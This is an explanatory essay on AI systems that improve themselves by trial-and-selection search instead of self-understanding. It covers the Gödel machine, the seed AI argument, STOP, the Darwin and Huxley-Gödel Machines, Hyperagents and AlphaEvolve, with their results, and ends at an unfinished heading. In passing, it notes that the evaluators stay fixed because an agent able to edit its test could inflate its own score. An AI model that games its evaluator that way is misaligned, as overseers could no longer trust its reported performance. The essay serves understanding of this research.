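# Black-Box Search as a Substitute for Self-Understanding in Self-Improving AI

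## What does it mean for an AI to improve itself by search instead of self-understanding?

A self-improving AI system is a program that changes its own code, or the algorithms it runs on, to do its work better. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", but he did not explain how to build one. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) dates the first concrete algorithms for self-improvement to the 1980s.

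Most current systems have a language model at the centre. The ordinary code around it (prompts, tools, workflow) turns the model into an agent that can work through a task. Engineers call this code the scaffold. An agent that can program can also edit its own scaffold. Deciding whether to accept such an edit is harder than writing it, which is now fairly easy.

Suppose a coding agent proposes to give itself a tool that runs a project's tests before it submits its work. It could justify the change in three ways. It could prove, from a formal description of itself and its tasks, that the tool raises its expected success. It could understand its own workings well enough to predict the gain. For example, it might know that it often submits code it has never run and that the tool would catch most of the resulting errors. Or it could run the old and new versions on the same hundred tasks and count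 how many each solves. Black-box search takes this third approach, proposing variants and keeping those that score well, so neither the system nor anyone else needs to know why they work.

### The Gödel machine

The pure case of acceptance by proof is a theoretical design. Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a computer whose starting software has two parts, a problem solver (which may be quite ordinary) and a proof searcher. The software also carries a list of axioms, statements that the machine takes as given. They describe how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory, what each computation costs, which inputs count as reward, what is known about the environment, and the starting software itself. The goal is a utility function, for instance the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

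$$u(s, Env) = E_{\mu}\left[\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the machine's current state, $Env$ is the state of its surroundings, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$, and $T$ is the last step of the machine's lifetime. $E_{\mu}$ averages over the ways the environment might respond.

The proof searcher generates programs that would rewrite the software, each paired with a proof about that program. It continues until it proves that running a rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the software as it is. The machine then runs that rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher. The searcher's instructions let it add only axioms and correct inferences from them, so a proof can't contain a false step.

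In that theorem, "leaving the software as it is" includes continuing the search, and therefore every better rewrite the search might still find. A machine that accepts a change has thus proved that waiting for a better one is not worthwhile. Schmidhuber could therefore claim that accepted changes are globally optimal, whereas an ordinary search may stop at a local optimum. But this optimality is relative to the axioms. If they misdescribe the environment, a change can be bad even though the proof is valid.

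This certainty requires the machine to pass up some improvements. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. As Schmidhuber acknowledged, even a machine with unlimited computing power must therefore ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove. A machine with finite computing power must also ignore those whose proofs it cannot find in time.

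Requiring a proof that a change will help rules out nearly every change to an agent built on a language model. Nobody has axioms to prove, for example, that a test-running tool will help a given model on a given kind of task. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that a tool tuned to one setup may confuse the agent in another. Their system replaces the proof with a score on coding tasks.

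### The seed AI argument

If proof isn't possible, the natural fallback is understanding. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) defined a "seed AI" as an AI designed for self-understanding and for recursive self-improvement, in which improvements help the AI make further improvements. In his writings from that period, when he worked at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), he made the fullest early case that a mind that understands its own design should improve faster than blind evolution.

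In the mailing-list thread *Re: seed AI*, a reader asked Yudkowsky what "understand" meant. He answered with a scale in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002). At the bottom is an optimizing compiler, which speeds up code without changing the algorithm and understands nothing in any real sense. At the next stage, a system can see what two different implementations of the same data structure have in common. At the stage after that, it can connect a measure of usefulness in its own thinking to the particular algorithm responsible. At the top stage, it can trace a general idea of intelligence through an introspective understanding of its own cognition down to its source code.

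The rival method is evolution, which Yudkowsky treated as design-and-test without the intelligence. Mutations are random, and an effect that does not show up immediately has no influence on selection. But a billion blind trials can often beat a few dozen rounds of human design.

An AI that improves itself by search has to divide its computing power between thinking up changes and testing them. Yudkowsky imagined a mind with 1,000 units of computing power, where testing one change takes 10. It can use 990 units to think up a single change and then test it, or it can test ten changes with 90 units of thought behind each, fifty with 10 each, or a hundred with no thought at all. He gave no formula for choosing among these, but he judged that larger things take more computing power to test and so justify more thought beforehand. He thought blind mutation might suit something the size of a sorting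 routine, but for whole minds he considered it a tool for "infant AIs" that were not yet able to do better.

Yudkowsky added two further advantages in the 2002 paper. The first is foresight. A designer can make several changes together, even if each is useless without the others, whereas evolution builds only what helps immediately. The second is feedback. Human culture has grown quickly, but the brains that produce it have stayed much the same. He called such a process weakly self-improving, because the improver stays constant while the material it works on grows. A seed AI would be strongly self-improving, because its gains would make the improver more intelligent. He did not promise fast progress at the start, when he thought human programmers would do almost all the work.

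The dialogue *Surprised by Brains* makes the same contrast humorously. Its sceptic cannot see how brains could ever optimize faster than evolution, since measuring one mutation's value takes millions of real-world tests.

The seed AI argument also covers which features survive self-improvement, and that part has aged better than the part about speed. A mind that redesigns itself can protect a feature that appears in its model of itself, because it can spot changes that would damage it. Evolution protects a feature only if selection favors it. Yudkowsky's example was a population of AIs bred for their chess results. Features they don't use for chess tend to disappear, and the loss shows up as improved efficiency.

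None of this was based on a running system. Yudkowsky also conceded that evolution had produced general intelligence without understanding anything, so a self-improving process might in theory do the same. This disturbed him because he could not see how to bring such a process within human morality.

### The search loop

The systems that researchers now build around language models mostly accept changes by testing them. The basic loop has four steps.

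1. Propose. A proposer, usually a language model, takes an existing version of the program or agent and writes a changed one, the candidate.
2. Run. An evaluator executes the candidate, often on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring.
3. Score. The evaluator turns the results into a number.
4. Keep. The outer loop, the procedure that picks which versions to build on, stores the candidate or throws it away. Many systems store a whole population, called an archive, and breed new candidates from it.

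In its simplest form, the method in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) is a program that asks a language model for several improved versions of a piece of code, returns the one that scores best, and then repeats the process.

Earlier programs used versions of this loop. In the 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO stored its rules of thumb as code that it could modify and test, but it depended heavily on its user to judge the results and prune the bad ones. Schmidhuber's "success-story algorithm" of the 1990s let a learner change itself and later undid changes that had not led to faster reward. Ren and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, describe both systems and attribute the long delay that followed to the size of the search. Earlier systems had to search through something like raw machine code or the connection strengths of a neural network. A language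 model narrows the search to changes that a programmer might plausibly make.

Zelikman and colleagues call a function black-box when a system can run it without any information about how it works inside. Applied to self-improvement, the word describes a system's basis for accepting a change, and the changes themselves need not be random. Older analyses often assumed that programs were random or listed without regard to the goal, but a language model that proposes changes has the goal in its prompt. The Self-Taught Optimizer also gives the model the essential parts of the scoring code. On Yudkowsky's budget, such systems fall somewhere in the middle, with a fair number of tries and a good deal of thought behind each.

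Reasoning shapes each candidate, but in the simplest form of the loop, the outer loop ignores that reasoning when selecting which candidates to keep. It keeps a high-scoring candidate even if the rationale behind it is mistaken, and may discard a low-scoring one even if the rationale is sound.

Testing can therefore accept the improvements that a Gödel machine must ignore because nobody can prove that they work. But it gives no certainty, even about the quantity it measures. A candidate that can solve half of all tasks of some kind will, by luck, solve at least seven out of ten about one time in six. A loop that tries dozens of candidates on a test this small will repeatedly get such lucky scores, and will tend to keep the candidates that earned them. Larger tests reduce this problem but cost more to run.

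### What a system can know about itself

A system that improves itself by search can still know things about itself. The phrase "understands its own source code", which recurs in early definitions of seed AI, covers different kinds of knowledge, and a modern agent can have one kind without another.

The easiest part of an agent for it to understand is its source code, or scaffold, which it can read like any other program. But much of what the agent does comes from the language model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, and reading the scaffold explains little about them. The agent can also learn a great deal from the record of its behaviour, which includes logs of past attempts, earlier edits and scores. For instance, it can learn that it ran out of time on six tasks because it kept reopening the same file.

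A model's internal states are whatever goes on inside it while it computes. Introspection is knowledge of those states that is caused by the states themselves, rather than inferred from behaviour or from general facts about language models. As a rough check, if a second agent with the same files and logs could have reached the same conclusion, the first did not need introspection. By this check, the agent that noticed its habit of reopening files did not need introspection, though what it learned is true and useful.

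People have the same gaps. Yudkowsky observed that a person can remember a birthday party but not the hippocampus encoding the memory. He expected machines to have better access to their own lower levels. It is an empirical question whether language models have any such access, and whether it is reliable enough to guide a redesign.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the other two kinds of knowledge can provide. Its agents receive the current source code, all previous patches, the execution logs and the scores of every run. None of this is introspective, but it is plenty of material for a self-model, meaning a representation of how a system works and what a change to it would do. An agent needs a good self-model to accept changes because it understands them. Introspection would be one way to get one, and it might be hard to replace for the part of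 an agent that consists of weights.

### What the search changes

Systems also differ in which part of themselves they modify. Ren and colleagues divide the field into methods that update the model's weights and methods that update the scaffold. Scaffold changes are typically faster and easier to reverse than weight changes. Supporting algorithms, the code that an agent or its training relies on but that isn't part of the agent, should be counted as a third target. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works largely on such algorithms.

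One system can change more than one of these. In Yu and colleagues' design, one agent edits an optimizer, a program that searches for the best solution to numerical problems, while a second agent rewrites both agents' instruction files. Their underlying language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, does not change.

Self-improving systems often leave the language model unchanged, which limits what "self-improvement" can mean. Zelikman and colleagues say theirs is not full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changes. Zhang and colleagues also freeze the model, citing cost and complexity, and they keep the outer loop fixed as well. These systems fall between what Yudkowsky calls weak and strong self-improvement. The scaffold that writes the next edit does get better, so some of the gain reaches the part of the system that makes improvements, but the model that does most of the thinking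 stays the same throughout the run.

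## How does an agent rewrite its own code by trial and selection?

In 2023, the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) applied trial and selection to a single short program. Later systems apply it to whole coding agents and keep many versions at once. Like STOP, most of them rely on the assumption that a program good at ordinary tasks will also be good at improving programs.

### Improving the improver

STOP begins with an improver, a program $I$ that takes three inputs: a utility function $u$, which scores solutions to some task; a current solution $s$, which is itself a piece of code; and a language model $L$. It returns a new solution that should score higher than the old one:

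$$s' = I(u, s, L)$$

Zelikman and colleagues wrote the first version, the seed improver, by hand. It simply returns the best-scoring of several versions that the model suggests.

An improver is also a piece of code, so an improver can work on it. All it needs is a score for improvers. Zelikman and colleagues took a set $D$ of ordinary tasks, which they call downstream tasks, and defined an improver's "meta-utility" as the average score of the solutions it produces on them:

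$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u\big(I(u,s,L)\big)$$

At each round, the current improver receives its own source code as the solution to improve, with the meta-utility as the score:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u},\, I_{t-1},\, L)$$

The seed improver $I_0$ has the model write several variants of $I_0$, tries each one on the downstream tasks, and returns the best as $I_1$. Then $I_1$ does the same to itself. The number of model calls grows quickly, because scoring one variant means running it on every downstream task, and each run makes its own calls to the model.

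The meta-utility measures how well an improver improves solutions to other problems, but nothing in this loop measures how well it improves improvers. Zelikman and colleagues argued only that the two skills are likely to go together. They also warned that a version with a higher meta-utility may be worse at rewriting itself, so a run can lose earlier progress.

Their main test was a puzzle called learning parity with noise. Each string of ten bits is labelled by whether it has an odd or even number of ones in a secret set of positions, which is the same for every string. A few of the labels are then flipped. A program is given the labelled strings and has to predict the true labels of new ones. Routine algebra would solve this if no labels were flipped, but computer scientists believe the flipped labels make it intractable for long strings, though ten bits is manageable. Zelikman and colleagues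 chose the puzzle partly because it is obscure, which made it less likely that the model had been trained on good solutions from the internet.

They scored improvers on 20 instances of the puzzle during the search and on 50 new ones afterwards. With GPT-4 as the model, the seed improver's solutions were right about 61% of the time, and the average over five runs rose during the first three rounds of self-improvement. The model often rewrote the improver as a textbook search method, most commonly beam search, which keeps a short list of the best attempts so far and builds on each.

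The prompts GPT-4 received while rewriting the improver had placeholders where the puzzle would go, so it could not tailor the code to parity directly. The resulting improver could therefore plausibly work on other tasks. Zelikman and colleagues took one of the better improvers after four rounds and ran it on five new tasks without further changes.

| Task | Seed improver | Improved improver |
|---|---|---|
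| 3-SAT (satisfy a logical formula) | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Parity without noise | 59.3% | 81.7% |
| Maxcut (split a network so as to cut the most links) | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| String grid distance | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Modified quadratic assignment | 20.6% | 22.1% |

It did better on all five tasks, by anywhere from less than two points to 54. This is decent evidence that the search had found a better general way to use the model. But the evidence comes from one improver, which the researchers picked because it had done well, and all five tasks are small puzzles that a program can score almost instantly.

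The loop also depends on how good the model is. With GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, an open-weight model, average performance fell as the rounds went on. GPT-3.5 started ahead of GPT-4, at 65%, because GPT-4 more often wrote elaborate solutions that ran out of time, but only three of GPT-3.5's 25 runs gained 3% or more. Its ideas were usually reasonable, but it implemented them badly. One kind of rewrite replaced random strings in the code, with a low probability for each line. This did little harm to a short puzzle solution but damaged the improver's own longer code. In other runs, the search settled on an improver that accidentally returned its input unchanged, which ended all progress. Mixtral's performance declined more slowly, partly because many of its edits were harmless, such as better documentation.

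STOP is vulnerable to such accidents because it keeps only one improver at a time. If it picks a bad one in one round, it still has to use it in the next.

### A population of coding agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues released in May 2025, keeps nearly every candidate in an archive. Each candidate is the full code of an agent. The archive starts with one deliberately simple agent, which runs on a frozen language model and has tools for running shell commands and editing files. The editing tool can only show or overwrite a whole file at a time.

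The agents earn their scores on one of two coding benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of problems that users reported in Python projects on GitHub. The agent has to change the project's code so that hidden tests pass. Polyglot contains smaller exercises in six programming languages, where most of the work is writing a solution in a single file.

Each iteration begins with the choice of a parent. If agent $i$ solves a share $\alpha_i$ of its tasks and already has $n_i$ working children, it receives the weight

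$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

and its chance of selection is its share of the total weight. The left-hand factor rewards a high score and the right-hand factor penalizes having been a parent often. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks is about ten times as likely to be chosen as one that solves 20%, if neither has children. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, the two are roughly level. No agent's chance ever falls to zero unless it has a perfect score, in which case there is nothing left for it to learn from.

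Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, diagnoses the parent's failures, although Zhang and colleagues describe the parent as analysing its own test logs. o1 receives the parent's code, the log of a failed attempt, the parent's proposed fix, the tests, which are hidden from the parent while it solves a task, and their results. Its instructions are to propose one improvement that would help on any project and to write it as a GitHub issue. The parent then makes the change in a copy of its own code. Because the request has the same form as a SWE-bench task, an agent that gets better at SWE-bench should also get better at modifying its own code.

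The system tests each child in stages to save money, since 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350 to run with the Claude model in the experiment. The first ten tasks check whether the child can still edit code, and about half of the children in the SWE-bench run could. Those that pass get 50 more tasks. A child that solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks in the archive's top two gets another 140, for a total of 200.

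Any child that runs and can still edit code then joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. Its score affects how often it reproduces. Keeping weaker agents turned out to be useful, because the ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent include two, from iterations 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents. A loop that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

After 80 iterations and about two weeks, at an estimated cost of $22,000, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the original. A competent engineer might have made the same kinds of changes. The agent could now view a range of lines and replace a specific piece of text. It also made several attempts at a task, used a model to choose among them, and took earlier attempts into account when making later ones.

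Polyglot gives a better idea of how much of such a gain is real. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, so most of the improvement carried over. The original agent scored about the same on both, so the 50 tasks do not seem to have been unusually easy. The selected agent probably scored lower on the full benchmark because the search had favoured agents that were lucky on the 50 tasks or happened to suit them. The SWE-bench figures come from tasks that the search used, so they may be partly inflated in the same way.

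### Removing parts of the system

To find out which parts mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran the search again with pieces missing.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, before any search | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
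| Always edits the top scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Without the archive, the system made almost no progress, and on Polyglot it made none. A bad edit leaves a weaker agent to make the next edit, and the system has no earlier version to go back to. Always choosing the top scorer as parent worked much better than having no archive but still fell well short of the full system, so it seems to help to use some lower-scoring agents as parents too.

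In the version where the original agent makes every edit, the search still produces better coding agents, but those agents never use their new abilities to write the next edit. This version achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 gained on Polyglot, so more than half of the improvement needed only an unimproved editor, an archive and a score. Self-improvement in the strict sense, where the improved agents write the edits, accounts for at most the remaining 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot.

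Even that share is uncertain. Each reduced version ran for the same number of iterations as the full system but cost about $10,000, less than half as much, and how it would have performed with an equal budget is unknown. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs of the full system only for Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. A ten-point gap is large compared with that variation, but there is no similar measure of variation between runs for SWE-bench.

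They also tested the finished agents on tasks that had not been used to evolve them. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the original agent and 30.7% for the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. Transfer in the other direction was weaker, with the Polyglot agent scoring 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the original. An agent evolved only on Python exercises did about as well in other languages as one evolved on all of them.

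Swapping the language model also gave uneven results. The SWE-bench agent had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its design raised the score of OpenAI's o3-mini from 23.0% to 33.0% and that of the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 59.5%. The Polyglot agent had been tested with o3-mini throughout its evolution, and its design hardly helped either Claude model, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues count this as further evidence that the improvements generalize. I think it is more likely that o3-mini handled the original design badly and the Polyglot search mostly repaired that, bringing o3-mini up to where the Claude models already were.

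### Does a better coder make a better self-modifier?

The Darwin Gödel Machine picks parents largely by their benchmark scores, on the assumption that a strong coder will also write good edits to itself. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), a system from the same year, relies on this assumption even more. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes SICA as having the best-scoring agent so far make the next edit.

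Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, checked the assumption against what actually happened in such searches. They borrowed a term from biology, the clade, meaning an ancestor together with all its descendants. What a search should want from a parent, they argued, is a clade that eventually contains an excellent agent. They call the expected score of the best agent in the clade its clade-metaproductivity, or CMP:

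$$\mathrm{CMP}(T, a) = E\left[\max_{a' \in C(T_B,\, a)} U(a')\right]$$

Here $T$ is the family tree so far, $T_B$ is the tree when the budget runs out, $C(T_B, a)$ is the clade of agent $a$ in that final tree, and $U$ is an agent's true success rate on the benchmark. This form assumes the search can identify the best agent at the end.

After each search finished, Wang and colleagues compared the number used to choose parents with the best score each agent's descendants reached. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.285 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.444 for SICA. On Polyglot, it was 0.383 and 0.274. These figures give more weight to predictions based on more test results. Better coders tend to have better descendants, but the link is weak, since a correlation of 0.285 accounts for about 8% of the variation.

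An edit could raise an agent's score without making the agent better at improving itself. For example, the edit might make the agent attempt every task three times and submit the best attempt. The agent's score would go up, but it may be no better at spotting what is wrong with its own design, and its code would be longer and harder to change.

Wang and colleagues' system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, judges an agent by the share of passes in the pooled test results of its clade, which is the agent and all its descendants. Suppose each agent attempts 60 tasks. Agent A solves 30 and its two children solve 20 and 22, while agent B solves 24 and its two children solve 30 and 33. A has the better individual score, but its clade has passed 40% of its tests and B's has passed 48%, so the system favours B.

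This estimate correlated with the descendants' best score at 0.778 on SWE-bench and 0.626 on Polyglot. Wang and colleagues left out the branch that contained the best descendant to avoid predicting a result from itself. The comparison still favors their method somewhat, because the estimate draws on an agent's other descendants, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's score does not use that information. A new agent has no children, so its clade contains only itself and the estimate is just its own score.

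The Huxley-Gödel Machine also tests agents more efficiently. The Darwin Gödel Machine runs every working child on a whole block of tasks, even if the child fails the first nine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine assigns one task at a time and gives more tasks to agents that look promising. It chooses agents by Thompson sampling, a standard method that draws a random success rate for each agent from the range its record makes plausible and picks the agent with the highest draw. An agent with few results has a wide range, so it still gets tested occasionally. The system creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents, which allows about 55 agents for 800 tests.

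Three systems started from the same agent, which solved 40% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, and had 800 tests each. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3% and SICA 50.0%, a gap of two tasks between neighbouring systems. SICA also ran into repeated errors less than halfway through. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's saving in computing time is more convincing than its lead in score. It used 517 processor-hours, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, though some of the saving comes from running edits and tests in parallel.

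In a longer search on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the system's score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained much more, 30 points, but from a much weaker starting point. Wang and colleagues then tested the winning agent on 207 tasks that the search had never used, from the sister benchmark SWE-bench Lite. It solved 40.1% of them, compared with 34.8% for its ancestor and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed system running the same model. The lead over SWE-agent is only one task, which supports the "human-level" in the paper's title but not a claim of "better than human".

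Wang and colleagues also prove that a system with access to every agent's true CMP could make the same decisions to accept or reject a change as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The proof relies on large simplifications: only the final agent's score matters, tests are repeatable, proofs use no budget, and every edit uses one unit of it. A real search never has the true CMP, because it is an average over futures that have not happened. The Huxley-Gödel Machine has only a better forecast of later benchmark scores.

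### Making the editing procedure editable

The assumption that task skill and editing skill go together is much harder to defend outside programming. An agent that becomes better at judging scientific papers does not necessarily become better at rewriting Python. The Darwin Gödel Machine is also limited even within programming, because its agents cannot change the diagnosis step that determines what they work on.

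*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts a task agent and a meta agent into one editable program. The task agent does the work that the benchmark scores, and the meta agent can edit both the task agent and itself. The meta agent's initial instruction is little more than to modify any part of the code. It can see earlier agents, their results and the number of iterations remaining. The archive and the method of choosing parents are similar to those of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

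On Polyglot, this flexibility brought no clear advantage. The best agents reached a median of 26.7% on the full benchmark, compared with 30.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, though they started lower, at 8.4%. The researchers therefore tried two other kinds of task. In one, the agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In the other, it writes a reward function, the formula from which a simulated four-legged robot learns to move. During the search, the robot had to walk forward. In the final test, it had to raise its body as high off the ground as possible, which requires jumping.

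The table gives median scores from five runs of each version, on tasks that the search had not used.

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Meta agent fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, unchanged | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

As in the earlier system, removing either the archive or the editor's self-improvement seriously hurts performance. However, the starting agent scored zero on paper review because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so that score doesn't measure how well it judges papers. Part of what the agents learned in the successful runs was how to submit an answer correctly, and a version that stayed at zero may have failed only at that.

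The comparison with the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine, in which people rewrote the fixed diagnosis step for each new kind of task, is more informative. Hyperagents scored higher on both tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant. An editable meta agent therefore seems to remove the need for that manual work, with results at least about as good.

To test whether the meta agents had learned anything general about making improvements, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues moved hyperagents from the paper and robot runs to a new task, grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. They froze each meta agent and let it produce new task agents for 50 iterations. The original meta agent had a median gain of zero, while the transferred hyperagents gained 0.630. Transferring only the meta agent and pairing it with the original task agent gave a gain of 0.620, while transferring only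 the task agent gave 0.100. Almost all of the benefit therefore came from the meta agent, which writes the edits. Among other things, the transferred meta agents had added code that recorded scores over time and kept notes on the effects of earlier changes.

This is the most direct evidence so far that a search can improve its own way of searching. However, the benefit seems to be a better starting point more than a better final result. With 200 iterations and meta agents that were free to keep changing, hyperagents from the earlier runs reached 0.640 and ones that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was also not significant. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that they have not shown self-accelerating improvement.

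### What the systems cannot change

Every one of these systems has a boundary around the code that it can edit.

| System | What it can rewrite | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | The improver, including how it picks among candidates | Language model, task scores, number of rounds |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools, prompts and workflow | Language models, benchmark, diagnosis step, archive, choice of parents |
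| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's tools, prompts and workflow | Language models, benchmark, rules for choosing which agent to edit or test |
| Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta agent | Language models, evaluator, task data, number of iterations, choice of parents |

STOP is the oldest of these systems, but its selection procedure is the most open to change. Its improver contains the code that compares candidates and picks a winner, so GPT-4 changed the selection procedure itself when it rewrote the improver as a beam search. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, that code belongs to the fixed outer loop. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report preliminary experiments in which hyperagents modify how parents are chosen, but they kept parent selection fixed in their main results.

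The evaluator is fixed in all four because an agent that could edit it could raise its score by making the test easier, and scores from different points in the run would no longer be comparable. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues give both reasons, along with safety, for not letting the agent change the evaluator.

The frozen language model probably limits the systems more than anything else on the list. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a change the Darwin Gödel Machine could not have made to itself, raised the best SWE-bench agent's score from 50.0% to 59.5% with no further search.

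## What does AlphaEvolve-style search find, and where do its gains come from?

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, runs a loop much like those in the previous section, but it searches for better algorithms instead of better agents. Although its own code stays almost entirely fixed, it counts as a self-improving system because some of the algorithms it has improved help train Gemini, the language model that writes its candidates. Many of its other results are mathematical objects that a short program can check, so they are better evidence of what a search can find than an agent's benchmark score.

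### How AlphaEvolve works

In *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), a person defines what counts as a good solution and supplies a description of the problem, a first program and an evaluator. The first program has to run, but it can be as crude as a function that always returns the same number. Special comments mark the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. If the task is to find the largest network with some property, the evaluator runs the candidate program to build a network, checks the property and returns the network's size.

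The loop then repeats these steps:

1. The program database supplies a parent program, along with other earlier programs as inspiration.
2. AlphaEvolve builds a prompt from these programs, their scores, the user's instructions and any background material, such as equations or research papers.
3. Gemini writes an edit to the parent, usually as a list of passages to find and the text that should replace them.
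4. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it.
5. The database stores promising programs with their scores.

AlphaEvolve's database serves the same purpose as the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive. It has to keep good programs while keeping them varied, and it uses ideas from two older methods to do this. MAP-Elites groups programs by features such as length and keeps the best in each category, so a short program competes only with other short ones. Island models divide the population into groups that evolve separately, which stops one early success from taking over the whole population.

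In the 2025 experiments, Gemini 2.0 Flash produced candidates quickly, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro contributed occasional better ones. The evaluator can start with easy tests and drop candidates that fail them. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, evolved a single Python function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from its language model. AlphaEvolve can evolve files of several hundred lines in any programming language and needs only thousands of samples. Because it needs fewer samples, it can use about 100 hours of computing to test one candidate.

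AlphaEvolve does change one part of itself during a run. The model can suggest additions to its own instructions, and these evolve alongside the programs, in a separate database.

Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of AlphaEvolve mattered by removing them one at a time. They tried five reduced versions on matrix multiplication and two on a sphere-packing problem, and every removal made the results worse. One version removed evolution by showing the model the same initial program every time, so no candidate could build on another. These results are good evidence that the parts helped on these two problems, but the full system had already done well on both, and each version had only three runs.

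### Improvements to Google's own systems

Google applied AlphaEvolve to four parts of its computing infrastructure.

| Target | What AlphaEvolve changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre scheduling | The rule that ranks machines for each job | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources |
| Gemini training | The rule that splits up large matrix multiplications | 23% average speedup of one kernel, 1% less training time |
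| AI chip design | An arithmetic circuit | Fewer unnecessary bits |
| Running a trained model | Compiler-generated code for attention, a core operation in language models | 32% speedup of the attention kernel in one configuration |

The scheduling rule is short enough to explain in full. A machine becomes partly useless when it runs out of one resource, such as memory, while it still has plenty of another, such as processor time. Google's scheduler therefore has to choose machines in a way that uses both evenly. Let $c$ be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would take, and $m$ the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's rule gives the machine the score

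$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

and the scheduler favours the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job would take half of the free processor capacity and half of the free memory on one machine. That machine scores −3. On another machine, the job would take half of the processor capacity but only a tenth of the memory. That machine scores −5.8, because the two fractions in the formula grow when the shares are unequal. The rule prefers the first machine, where the job leaves a balanced remainder.

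The search scored candidates in a simulator that used past workloads. Google then tested the best rule on recent workloads that the search had not used and installed it across all its data centres, where measurements confirmed the gain. Engineers preferred this rule to a neural network from deep reinforcement learning, partly because they could read and debug the rule. A black-box search can thus produce a rule that a person can understand in a few minutes, even though the search used no explanation of why the rule works.

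The kernel result is the one that feeds back into Gemini. A kernel is a small program written for a particular chip, and this one multiplies matrices during training. It has to cut large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrices' shapes and on details of the hardware. Google collected matrix shapes from its engineers, used half of them to guide the search for a rule that chooses the tile size, and tested the result on the other half. With the new rule, the kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the rule experts had written. The work took days instead of the months engineers had previously needed.

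That speedup reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. If the whole saving comes from this kernel, the kernel accounts for only about 5% of training time, so even reducing its running time to zero would save no more than that. Each further gain has to come from another part of the system, and the parts that are easiest to improve will probably be improved first.

Novikov and colleagues call this a case of Gemini optimizing its own training process, which is true in the limited sense that Gemini wrote code that makes later versions of Gemini faster to train. But faster training does not by itself make a model better at proposing algorithms, unless Google uses the time saved for more training. Ten successive cuts of 1% would reduce training time by less than 10%. People also chose the kernel as a target, wrote the evaluator and decided to install the result. Novikov and colleagues describe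 the gains as moderate and say that each round of this feedback loop takes months. As a next step, they suggest improving the models more directly by training them on what AlphaEvolve achieves, so that a single model call would do more of what now takes a whole search.

The other two results are weaker evidence of discovery. Google's chip-design tools independently found the same unnecessary bits at a later stage. The attention speedup applies to only one configuration of one model, but it is still impressive because the compiler had already heavily optimized that code, and people rarely edit such code by hand.

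### Searching for mathematical objects

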